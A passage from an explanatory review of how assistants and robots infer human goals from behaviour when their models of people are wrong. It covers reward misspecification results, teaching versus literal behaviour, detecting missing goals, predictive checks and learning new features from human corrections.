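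An assistant can also infer the wrong goal when it is wrong about what actions lead to. Say Maya takes a bus that is on time 60 per cent of the time. Being on time is worth 10 to her and being late is worth 0, so the ride is worth 6 on average. An assistant that thinks the bus is on time only half the time could explain her choice with a value of 12 for being on time and 0 for being late. It could equally use −20 for being on time and 32 for being late, which also average 6, and conclude that she likes to be late.

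Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward function by its distance from the true one. The distance runs from 0, when the two rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, so in the worst case the inferred reward function is no closer to the true one than a reward function picked at random.

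They also considered a person who departs slightly from the assumed model in some unknown way. If small changes in reward change the policy only slightly, as in the Boltzmann and maximal-entropy models, then even a very small limit on the departure cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 1. For example, if turning right is worth 0.01 more to Maya than turning left, then at β = 1 she turns right 50.25 per cent of the time. If turning left is worth 0.01 more, she turns right 49.75 per cent of the time, so a change of half a percentage point in her behaviour reverses the inferred preference.

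Someone who turns right 50.25 per cent of the time may still care a lot about which way she turns, since she would behave the same way if turning right were worth 10 more to her and her β were 0.001. Requiring every candidate reward function to have some minimum size doesn't help, because an observer can reach the minimum by adding a potential, which has no effect on choices.

### When the error stays in proportion

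Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they first prove that the inferred reward can be badly wrong when actions vary continuously. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, whose most likely actions are the ones observed, and whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

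The proof constructs a person with a quirk at exactly the observed actions. Suppose Maya can set a lamp anywhere from dark to bright. She prefers the dark, but she also likes one tiny range of settings at the bright end. The assistant happens to see her choose a setting in that range and infers that she likes bright light. Its model of her was right about almost every other setting, so it was excellent by the usual measures. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the data and disappear at slightly different settings, and real habits are rarely that precise.

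Their main result rules out such people with two conditions:

- *A unique answer.* Exactly one set of reward parameters best explains the data under the person's true behavioural model.
- *Strong log-concavity.* As the reward parameters move away from the values that best explain an action, the logarithm of its probability falls at least as fast as a quadratic curve with a fixed curvature c. This has to hold for both the person and the assumed model.

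If θ* is the true set of reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

D is the behavioural model's error, measured as its average extra surprisal per action compared with a perfect forecast of the person's behaviour. The average covers only the states the person visits.

With plenty of data, the inferred reward is the one that fits best. At the true reward, the model's forecasts are worse than perfect by D. No reward can make them better than perfect, so the inferred reward can improve the fit by at most D. By log-concavity, moving a distance d away from the inferred reward worsens the fit by at least cd²/2. The true reward is therefore at most √(2D/c) away from the inferred one.

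The limit on the squared error is proportional to D, so halving D reduces the limit on the error itself by only about 30 per cent. The limit also depends strongly on the curvature c. If Maya chooses between coffee and tea with β = 1, and the difference in value could be anything from −3 to 3, then c is only 0.045, because her choices at either extreme are nearly certain and give little information about the exact difference. An extra surprisal of 0.01 nats then allows an error of up to 0.67.

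Hong and colleagues also derived limits on D for wrong beliefs about the effects of actions and for short-sightedness. Both limits shrink in proportion to the size of the bias, but they can still be very large. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit for short-sightedness is 500 nats per action, compared with a surprisal of 3 for Maya's unexpected right turn. The formula guarantees a small D if the bias is small enough, but the limit is too loose to be useful for a bias of this size.

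Log-concavity can also fail for ordinary behaviour. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it does not become attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found a nine-square grid in which moving up was best when the reward parameter was from 0 to 4 or from 6 to 10, but not when it was between 4 and 6.

### Tests with simulated and real people

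The theoretical limits on the error are so loose that experiments are better evidence of what usually happens. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. The observer had to infer the value of a goal worth 3, which had lava on the way to it and a nearer stopping place worth 1. The error in the inferred value grew more slowly than in proportion to the error in the observer's model of the person. The same was true when the simulated people were short-sighted instead.

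The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. The simulated players either misjudged how strong the thrusters were or had not finished learning the game.

For the human test, ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players as a group and treated its policy as the true human policy. They then gave the observer models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The error in the inferred position was smaller when the model contained more human play.

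This is encouraging, but the series of models was designed to lead straight to the right answer. A researcher who improves a model of human play by adding one bias at a time has no such guarantee, as Milli and Dragan's nine-item example illustrates. Every test also had only one unknown number, the value of a goal or the position of a pad.

### How the two results fit together

The number of unknowns explains much of the apparent conflict. Suppose the assistant in the corridor already knows that entering the kitchen is worth nothing to Maya, and must infer only the value of going on to the door. It divides 1.82 by its discount factor of 0.90 and gets 2.02 instead of 2, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the inferred reward by about 1 per cent. The reversal was possible only because the kitchen's reward was also unknown and Maya's behaviour could not determine both. Hong and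 colleagues exclude that situation by requiring a unique answer, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every reward function.

The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between reward parameters, so preferences of 0.01 and −0.01 count as almost the same. Skalse and Abate object that these preferences lead to opposite actions, while preferences of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same one. They also argue that real data rarely have a unique best explanation, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity is typical. These objections are sound, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of them as limitations. But Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case, and a sensible prior would not favour a reward of 90 for entering a kitchen followed by −98 for leaving it.

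Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that narrowing the set of candidate rewards can remove some of the worst cases. For instance, if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, the result will probably be close to the truth, provided the model is robust to the error within the set of simple rewards. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives another positive result, for a learner that cannot see the whole situation and has an imperfect model of how it changes. With suitable settings, the bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs, so halving the bias requires cutting that error to a quarter.

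Reliable inference from an imperfect behavioural model therefore depends on knowing a good deal about what the person might want. In some cases, knowing the type of bias may also be enough, even if the assumed strength is wrong. But an assistant that considers only a short list of possible rewards is stable because the list is short, and it will be confidently wrong if Maya cares about something that isn't on it.

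### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A behavioural model can also be wrong about whether the person is trying to communicate. Milli and Dragan call a person *literal* if they simply pursue their goal, and *pedagogic* if they choose actions to teach an observer what it is. An assistant can interpret the same action as literal or pedagogic.

Suppose an assistant is trying to infer whether Maya minds people walking on her lawn, and it starts from even odds. If she minds, she always takes the path. If she doesn't, a literal Maya, who isn't trying to teach the assistant anything, takes the path half the time, while a pedagogic Maya always crosses the lawn to show that she doesn't mind. The assistant sees her take the path. If it assumes she is literal, it infers a 2/3 probability that she minds. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it becomes certain that she minds. Wrongly assuming she is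 literal therefore leaves the assistant less sure than it could be, but wrongly assuming she is pedagogic can make it certain that she minds when she doesn't.

Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking of the ways to pair a person with a robot, judged by how well the two do together, such as how accurately the robot infers the goal. From best to worst, with ties allowed, the pairs are:

1. a pedagogic person with a robot that assumes teaching
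2. a pedagogic person with a literal-minded robot
3. a literal person with a literal-minded robot
4. a literal person with a robot that assumes teaching

Each step follows from a definition. The robot that assumes teaching is the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with one as the literal-minded robot does. A pedagogic person acts to teach the literal-minded robot, so that robot does at least as well with them as with a literal person. The literal-minded robot is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with one as the robot that assumes teaching does. Therefore, when each robot is paired with the wrong kind of person, the robot that assumes teaching never does better than the literal-minded one.

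Part of that difference comes from the person rather than the robot's assumption, since a teacher is easier to learn from. A designer choosing between the robots would want to know how much worse the literal-minded robot does than the other robot when the person is a teacher, and how much better it does when the person is literal. The proof doesn't establish which of these gaps is larger.

Data from people favour the literal-minded robot more clearly. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others, the teachers, knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points, and they often visited several safe colours or looped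 over safe tiles. The robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with non-teachers than the literal-minded robot did with teachers. The literal-minded robot was also more accurate than the other robot with both groups, although its lead with the teachers was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that people told to teach don't always do so. The pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 90 per cent of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70 per cent taught, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 per cent, and the other robot's accuracy barely changed. The robot that assumed teaching was still the more accurate of the two in this simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

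Milli and Dragan then gave the robot a model in which people mix literal and pedagogic actions. This model predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic one, but the robot's guesses about the rewards did not improve. They suggest that designers might do better to build simpler robots that are easier to teach.

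## How can a system notice that none of its candidate goals is right?

When none of the goals on an assistant's list is right, Bayes' rule still makes one of them look most likely, because it only compares the goals with each other. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking and revising a model fall outside Bayesian confirmation theory. They think researchers who treat Bayesian updating as the only way to learn from evidence tend to compare models without checking any of them.

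If the assistant uses Bayes' rule to estimate β along with the goal, a low estimate of β can still be a sign that none of its candidate goals is right. In the maze experiments, the best-fitting β was low when a model lacked the right explanation.

### A step up the stairs

Suppose there is a staircase opposite Maya's study door, but the assistant's list of goals still has only the kitchen and the front door. A step towards her goal is worth 1, as before, and a step away from it is worth 0. A step up the stairs leads to neither goal, so it is worth 0 under both. The assistant gives equal probability to Maya acting purposefully (β = 3) and at random (β = 0).

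Maya takes a step up. If she is acting purposefully, the probability of that step is the same whichever goal she has:

$$\frac{1}{e^{3}+1+1}=0.045$$

If she is acting at random, the probability of a step up is 1/3. Seeing one doesn't change the odds between the kitchen and the front door, but it raises the probability that she is acting at random from 0.50 to 0.88. A second step up raises it to 0.98.

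Maya is walking straight upstairs, not moving at random. A random walker would take ten such steps in a row only once in 59,000 attempts. The random explanation still fits best because both candidate goals predict her steps far worse. A low β under every listed goal therefore describes Maya poorly, but it is a useful sign that her goal may be missing from the list.

### How a wrong goal can look certain

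The probabilities of the goals themselves can be badly misleading here. Suppose the stairs rise towards the front of the house, so that each step up is worth 0.2 to Maya if she wants the front door. A step up then has probability 0.08 if she wants the front door and 0.045 if she wants the kitchen. If the two goals start out equally probable and the assistant keeps β fixed at 3, ten steps up make it 99.6 per cent sure that she wants the front door. But those ten steps are 1.7 million times as probable if she is moving at random as they are if she wants the front door.

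Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, found the same problem with a simulated robot arm that helps its operator steer it. They moved the arm along the best path to a goal the robot did not know about. The robot's belief in one of its known goals quickly rose to 1, and a robot that relied on this belief would have taken full control from the operator. The estimated β, however, stayed low for every known goal.

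The robot estimates a separate β for each goal by dividing the time elapsed by how much worse the operator's path is than the best path to that goal. It takes a larger share of the control as β for the leading goal rises, and leaves the operator in full control when β is low. Eleven people tried it using a keyboard. When they were heading for a goal the robot knew, it helped about as much as an ordinary assistant that fixed β at 1. When the robot did not know their goal, they strayed less from the intended path and pressed fewer keys than with the ordinary assistant, which kept pulling them towards a goal it knew. They did about as well as they did with no help, which is the most one could expect from a robot that had handed back control.

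### Learning from demonstrations

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea to a robot that considers a continuous range of goals instead of a short list. The robot describes each path of its arm by a few *features*, such as how far the cup in its hand stays from the table. A goal is a set of weights θ on these features. If Φ(x) stands for the feature totals of path x, the cost of the path is θᵀΦ(x), each total multiplied by its weight and added up. People choose paths by the Boltzmann rule, with a minus sign because they want low costs:

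$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)}$$

The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), which assigns a probability to every combination of weights θ and rationality β. After each demonstration x, it multiplies each probability by P(x | θ, β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so β can be interpreted only if the weights have a fixed overall size. Bobu and colleagues therefore require the squares of the weights to add up to 1. A low β then means the same thing for every goal, so the robot can use one threshold for all weights and raise an alarm when the most probable β is below it.

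The joint belief also protects the robot from learning the wrong thing from a demonstration it can't explain, with no need for a separate rule. When β is close to zero, every set of weights predicts nearly the same behaviour, so the demonstration barely changes the robot's estimate of the weights.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot used three features, which measured efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights for these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

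| What people tried to do | Did the robot have this feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | A very low β, with no set of weights favoured |
| The same, but from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a high β for avoiding the laptop |
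| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all twelve |

The results for the laptop and for the body in its original position are what the method is meant to produce. But the two careless demonstrations near the laptop had a large effect. The most probable β was about 100 given one good demonstration, but about 1 given all twelve.

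Keeping the cup close to the table was one of the robot's candidate goals, but people's movements only partly matched it. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and then ran along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural. An alarm would arguably have been correct here, because the feature was not quite what people mean by keeping a cup close to a table.

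### How much to learn from a push

People also correct robots by pushing them. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot's arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but her push also moves the arm nearer the table, so an ordinary learning robot infers that she wants the arm to stay low.

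The joint belief takes too long to compute while someone is pushing, so the 2020 method estimates β from the push alone. The reasoning is that people don't waste effort. If the woman had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^{2}-\lVert u^{*}\rVert^{2}\right)}$$

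Here k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ is how much people mind the effort. Suppose only the downward part of a push changes the arm's distance from the table. Someone who pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1 has a squared effort of 10, when pushing straight down would have taken only 9. Someone who pushes down with 3 and sideways with 4 has a squared effort of 25 for the same result. The wasted effort is 1 for the first push and 16 for the second, so the estimate of β from the second push is one sixteenth as large.

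The robot turns this estimate into a probability w that its features explain the push, and learns in proportion:

$$\hat\theta'=\hat\theta-\alpha\,w\,\big(\Phi(x_{\text{pushed}})-\Phi(x_{\text{planned}})\big)$$

The number α sets the speed of learning. If w is 1, this is the ordinary update, and if w is 0, the weights do not change. For example, if a push cuts the total distance from the table by 2 and α is 0.1, a fully explained push (w = 1) raises the weight on that distance by 0.2, while a push with w = 0.05 raises it by 0.01.

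To calibrate w, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 more people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these trials, and the researchers later calculated what β would have been if it had known about some features and not others. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was trying to correct, and close to zero when it did not. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people did not intend to teach it.

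Another 12 people taught the robot in real time. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers measured regret as the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the path they had asked people to teach. Estimating β instead of keeping it fixed significantly lowered regret when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when the robot had it (p = 0.9991).

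Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not rate that robot significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because the robot can notice that a push concerns something unknown without knowing that it should keep the cup upright. The test was also fairly easy, since the robot was calibrated on labelled pushes on the same arm, about the same kinds of fault. Bobu and colleagues could not yet automate this calibration.

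### When an unknown concern resembles a known one

The method failed when people stood in a different place and again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, because some of their paths also happened to keep it away from the laptop. From a typical one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other paths took the shortest route that avoided the person's body and ignored the laptop, and the robot correctly found these hard to explain. Given all twelve demonstrations together, it still favoured protecting the laptop as the goal, but with a lower β than when people had really been avoiding the laptop.

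The same thing could happen in Maya's corridor. Suppose she buys her coffee from a van outside whenever her father is asleep beside the kitchen. She walks straight to the front door, so the goal "front door" explains every step and β stays high. The assistant has no reason to suspect it has overlooked her father. It can find out only on a morning when he is away and she turns left.

A richer set of features makes the robot less likely to lack the right goal, but more likely to have a wrong goal that fits the person's action. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit and recommend more varied evidence, since a wrong goal that explains one action is unlikely to explain many different ones.

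### Finding the neglected feature

A single β can show that something is wrong without showing what. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β, so the model can represent someone who is careful about keeping a cup upright but careless about its distance from a laptop. The robot detects neglected features from how much people's demonstrations vary. If someone keeps the cup upright every time but passes the laptop at a different distance each time, they were probably not attending to the laptop. To judge whether the variation is large, the robot compares it with simulated demonstrations in which the planner either accounted for the feature or ignored it.

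High variation can mean that the person does not care about the laptop (its weight is zero), or that they care but had too much else to think about (its β is zero). The predictions depend only on the product of weight and β, so the demonstrations cannot show which one is zero. Merker and colleagues' robot therefore names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also proposes targeted queries for underspecified rewards, but its queries are about people's preferences.

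In a test with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature led to demonstrations that improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. When the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, the reward got worse by 0.018, and showing people what it had learned so far did no better. The researchers made the robot name the right feature every time, so the test measured the benefit of a correct diagnosis, not how often the robot would make one. They tested detection only with simulated people. The method also works only if the laptop is already among its features, so it can't discover a concern that nobody listed.

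### How long detection takes

A moving robot needs to detect its mistakes early enough to react. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculated how quickly a robot could notice that a pedestrian was not doing what it expected. The robot assumed that a person in a bookshop was walking to the door. It started with even odds between β = 1 and β = 0, and had to become 90 per cent sure of β = 0. The calculated times are lower limits because the researchers searched for the human movements that would lead to detection fastest.

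The fastest possible detection took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. The robot received a new observation about every 0.45 seconds, so detection took two to six observations. A person walking at 0.6 metres per second could cover 1.6 metres in 2.72 seconds. Detection was quick in the open space near the door, where someone could walk directly away from it, and slow in a cramped corner, where a person would have to start the same way whether or not they were heading for the door. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should be more careful around people in confined spaces.

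Detection also took longer when the robot began with more confidence in its model. On the staircase, each step up multiplies the odds of β = 0 by 7.4. To become 90 per cent sure that β = 0, an assistant needs two steps if it starts with a probability of 0.5, four if it starts with 0.01, and nine if it starts with one in a million. An assistant that takes spoken orders can run a similar check on the first few it receives, before it becomes confident.

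This is a problem for an assistant that knows Maya well. After watching her walk straight to the kitchen on ten mornings, it should be confident that she acts purposefully. But that isn't evidence that its list of goals is complete, and a single β has to represent both her purposefulness and the list's completeness. A designer could avoid the conflict by keeping β as a lasting estimate of Maya's habits and adding a separate hypothesis, "none of these goals", whose probability never falls below, say, 0.01.

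### Would the model have produced this record?

Statisticians have a more general way to test a model without comparing it to another model. In a *posterior predictive check*, they use the fitted model to simulate many new datasets, calculate some summary of each, and see where the same summary of the real data falls among them. The *posterior predictive p-value* is the share of simulated datasets whose summary is at least as extreme as the real one.

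Suppose the assistant's model implies that Maya will do something unexplained on 5 per cent of mornings. Over 20 mornings, it expects one such action. The probability of four or more is

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{20}{i}\,0.05^{\,i}\,0.95^{\,20-i}=0.016$$

If she does four unexplained things in 20 mornings, then either something unlikely has happened or the model is wrong.

The 5 per cent must come from somewhere other than those 20 mornings. If the assistant estimates the rate from the same record, it gets 20 per cent, so four unexplained actions are just what it expects. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) calls this using the data twice, and instead compares the model's simulations with new data. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) fits the model to one part of the record and tests it on the rest. It proves that, with enough data,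 a correct model's p-values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a p-value below 0.05 occurs 5 per cent of the time. However, splitting the record leaves the assistant fewer mornings from which to learn about Maya.

A check can also miss a fault because it uses the wrong summary. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) makes the general point that a check's power depends on the summaries chosen for it. Suppose Maya goes upstairs on seven mornings out of 140, exactly 5 per cent, and all seven are Sundays. A check that counts unexplained actions passes the model. A check that counts how many of them fall on a Sunday rejects it. Seven actions spread at random over the 140 mornings would all land on Sundays only about once in two million times, so Maya probably has something to do upstairs on Sundays.

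In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent chooses the summaries. In each round, it writes eight that might expose differences between people's choices and those of the best current model. It passes any difference that is significant at the 0.05 level to other agents, which try to write a better model. If the eight summaries were independent, a correct model would fail at least one about a third of the time. These false alarms do little harm in a search for new theories, because each new model is still tested on how well it predicts the data. But an assistant that questioned Maya after every failure would often bother her even when its model was correct.

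Their experiments include an example of a fault that an average could hide. People saw two sequences of coin flips and chose the one that looked more random. They seldom chose a sequence of all heads or all tails, whatever the alternative was. The best earlier model predicted that they would be closer to indifferent when the alternative also had long runs. The researchers found this discrepancy by searching features of the sequences after the experiment.

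With enough data, any model of a person will fail some check, because no such model is exactly right. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) applies posterior predictive checks to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that fails for the red and blue buses. Psychologists have known since 1977 that people violate this condition when they judge similarity, so the paper uses the checks to judge whether the model is useful, not whether it is correct. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a test that allows for small errors. The researchers simulated 2,000 datasets for each group of participants and compared three averages, such as how often participants switched their choice, with the real ones. For each average, they accepted the model if more than 97.5 per cent of the simulated values were within 0.05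 of the real value, rejected it if fewer than 2.5 per cent were, and otherwise left it undecided.

A household assistant also needs a tolerance of this kind, but the right one depends on what the assistant will do with the model. A model that misses one Sunday in twenty is accurate enough for boiling the kettle, but locking the upstairs rooms calls for a stricter tolerance.

### What a test of fit cannot detect

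None of these tests can distinguish a missing goal from real randomness. Suppose Maya goes left, right and upstairs equally often, in no particular order. She may be wandering while she talks on the phone, or collecting things for a trip from a list the assistant has never seen. Both explanations can give each direction a probability of one-third. A pattern in her movements would count against randomness, but without one the assistant can't tell which explanation is right. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a very clumsy operator heading for a known goal may look like someone attempting a new task.

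An alarm also does not show which part of the model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong behavioural model. If Maya wants coffee and keeps looking for her mug by the front door, β for the goal "kitchen" falls even though that goal is right. Adding new goals to the assistant's list would not correct the error, which is in its model of how Maya behaves.

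The more serious limit is that a wrong model can predict well. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), which studies statistical models written by language models, proves that enough new data will expose any model whose predictions fall short of the best possible by more than a set margin. The proof needs a reference score for the best possible predictions, which nobody has for Maya. Even with that score, the theory that she turns right because she enjoys turning right would pass the test, because its predictions are perfect.

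A model that estimates its own noise can hide a fault in a similar way. *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) examines methods that reconstruct a hidden quantity from indirect measurements. These methods use a fixed set of building blocks, as the robot arm builds goals from a fixed set of features, and some of the necessary blocks were missing. Across a series of 31 settings, the share of the hidden quantity that lay inside the model's error margins fell from 85 to 33 per cent. The error margins for the measurements stayed about as reliable as they should have been, because the estimated noise had absorbed the error. A test designed to detect missing blocks did so every time in 39 of 40 settings, but when the error was spread evenly over everything the model lacked, its detection rate was typically no higher than its false-alarm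 rate. Fixing the noise at its true value made the poor fit visible, but the conclusions about the hidden quantity were still wrong.

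## Where does a better model come from once the old one is rejected?

If Maya walks upstairs and neither the kitchen nor the front door explains it, the assistant can take a low estimate of β as a sign that its list of goals may be incomplete. But Bayes' rule can't add "upstairs" to the list, because it only changes the probabilities of goals already there. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, point out that most computational models of human goal inference start from a small, fixed set of goals, so they don't explain how people come up with possible goals.

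### The price of a new goal

The assistant can easily invent a goal that fits whatever Maya has just done. Suppose the old model gave her action a probability of 0.05, and the assistant then thinks of a new goal that gives it 0.9. If the new goal has a prior probability of 0.01 and she repeats the action, the calculation goes as follows.

| | Old model | New goal | Probability of the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
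| Before the action | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After one action | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.050 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.15 |
| After two actions | 0.99 × 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081 | 0.77 |

With a prior of 0.01, the new goal is still less probable than the old model after one action, but more probable after two. If the assistant gave the goal even odds because it fitted the action so well, it would be 95 per cent sure of the goal after one action, but it would have counted that action twice, once to set the prior and once to update it. The prior should be what the assistant would have given the goal before seeing the action, and it has to be shared with all the other goals the assistant might have invented instead. If a hundred such goals split the 0.01 equally, the right one needs four actions to become more probable than the old model.

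A new goal also has to explain what the person did earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. The stack reads "ink", so "pink" comes to mind, but then the person puts a T on top of the P. "Pink" would still complete the stack, but it doesn't explain that move, because someone spelling "pink" would need the P and leave it uncovered.

Their algorithm keeps a few guesses at a time. After each action it proposes new words that the latest stack suggests, and gives each proposed goal g the weight

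$$w(g)=\frac{P(g)\,P(\text{all actions so far}\mid g)}{Q(g\mid\text{latest action})}$$

Q is the chance that the latest action would suggest goal g. Dividing by Q stops an obvious goal from gaining probability just because it is obvious. If filling a kettle suggests making tea 90 times in a hundred and descaling it once, tea comes up 90 times as often, but each suggestion of tea counts for a ninetieth as much as one of descaling.

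Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this on 100 people, who watched the stacking and typed in any English words they thought likely. The algorithm's guesses scored 0.35 against people's, on a scale of overlap from 0 to 1, when it tracked two words at a time. Exact inference over every possible word, up to 807, scored 0.31, and proposals with no check on earlier actions scored 0.30 to 0.32. People scored only 0.44 against one another. The gaps are small, but in scenarios like "pink", both people and the algorithm were much more accurate than the unchecked proposals.

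### Learning a missing concern from the person

A robot that describes goals by a list of features can ask the person to teach it a new one. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, developed a method that works in four steps:

1. Someone pushes the robot's arm, and a low estimate of β for the push prompts the robot to ask for help.
2. The person gives it several *feature traces*. For each one, they put the robot's hand where the problem is worst, such as directly above a laptop, and move it away until the problem is gone.
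3. A small neural network learns to give every position a score between 0 and 1, which becomes the new feature. Each position in a trace should score higher than the ones after it, all the starting points should score alike, and so should all the end points.
4. The robot adds the feature to its reward function with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original push and uses it to adjust the weight.

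Traces provide a lot of data for little effort. One trace of 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 7,410. The network learns from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry rule, which allows for an unsteady hand that briefly moves the wrong way.

The researchers compared this with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. In three tasks with one feature missing, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more positions. Twelve people then taught three features to a simulated arm. On average, their features were less accurate than the experts', though not significantly, and far better than an untrained network's. Rewards built on their features were still better than those learned from experts' demonstrations.

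However, the researchers told the participants which feature to teach, and the researchers themselves supplied the corrections that set its weight. Someone who has just pushed a robot away may not know exactly what bothered them, or may care about something they find too abstract to demonstrate, such as comfort. Nearly all the participants also had technical backgrounds, which gave them an advantage over Maya.

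Traces can be ambiguous too. If Maya teaches a robot to keep away from her sleeping father by moving it away from his chair, the traces fit "distance from the chair" just as well, and the robot will disturb him when he naps on the sofa. She would have to give traces with him in several places to rule out the chair. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn before they start work. The person teaches the robot each feature separately, then teaches it how to combine them.

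### Restoring a concern that demonstrations neglected

Sometimes the feature is already on the robot's list, but the robot learned from the demonstrations to ignore it. Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It compares possible sets of neglected features, picks the set that best predicts the observed variation, and asks about the features in it. Four features give 16 possible sets and eight give 256, so in the larger simulation the language model GPT-5.2 first removed features that few people would care about, such as the cup's distance from an apple.

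The method then assumes that in the new demonstrations the person took care over the named features and not the other features, and that in the old ones they did the reverse. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this recovered the reward better than asking about randomly chosen features.

In the test with 12 people, much of the benefit came from that assumption. Without it, the demonstrations people gave after the robot named a feature made the learned reward worse. When the researchers applied the assumption to the demonstrations from every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But the assumption is only justified if the robot has told people what to attend to. Participants who had watched the robot's current behaviour instead of being told often misidentified the neglected feature.

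Merker and colleagues had also expected people to find the named requests less demanding and to prefer them, but neither turned out to be true. Five participants preferred hearing the feature named, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

### Goals proposed by a language model

A language model can suggest goals without interrupting anyone. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a method called LAIP, in which a language model writes a list of hypotheses, usually 20, about what the person wants. At each step, the model estimates how probable each available action would be under each hypothesis, and an ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule.

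In one test, a person saw that a Chinese restaurant was open but walked on, past a Mexican one, until they could see a Japanese one. The Japanese restaurant was closed, so they went back and ate Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP, which uses the language model GPT-4o, gave this ranking a probability of 48 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when GPT-4o judged the same 20 hypotheses directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP lowered the ranking's probability to 0.3 per cent.

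Gelpí and colleagues also used 300 questions from the MMToM-QA benchmark about what someone searching a flat is looking for. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

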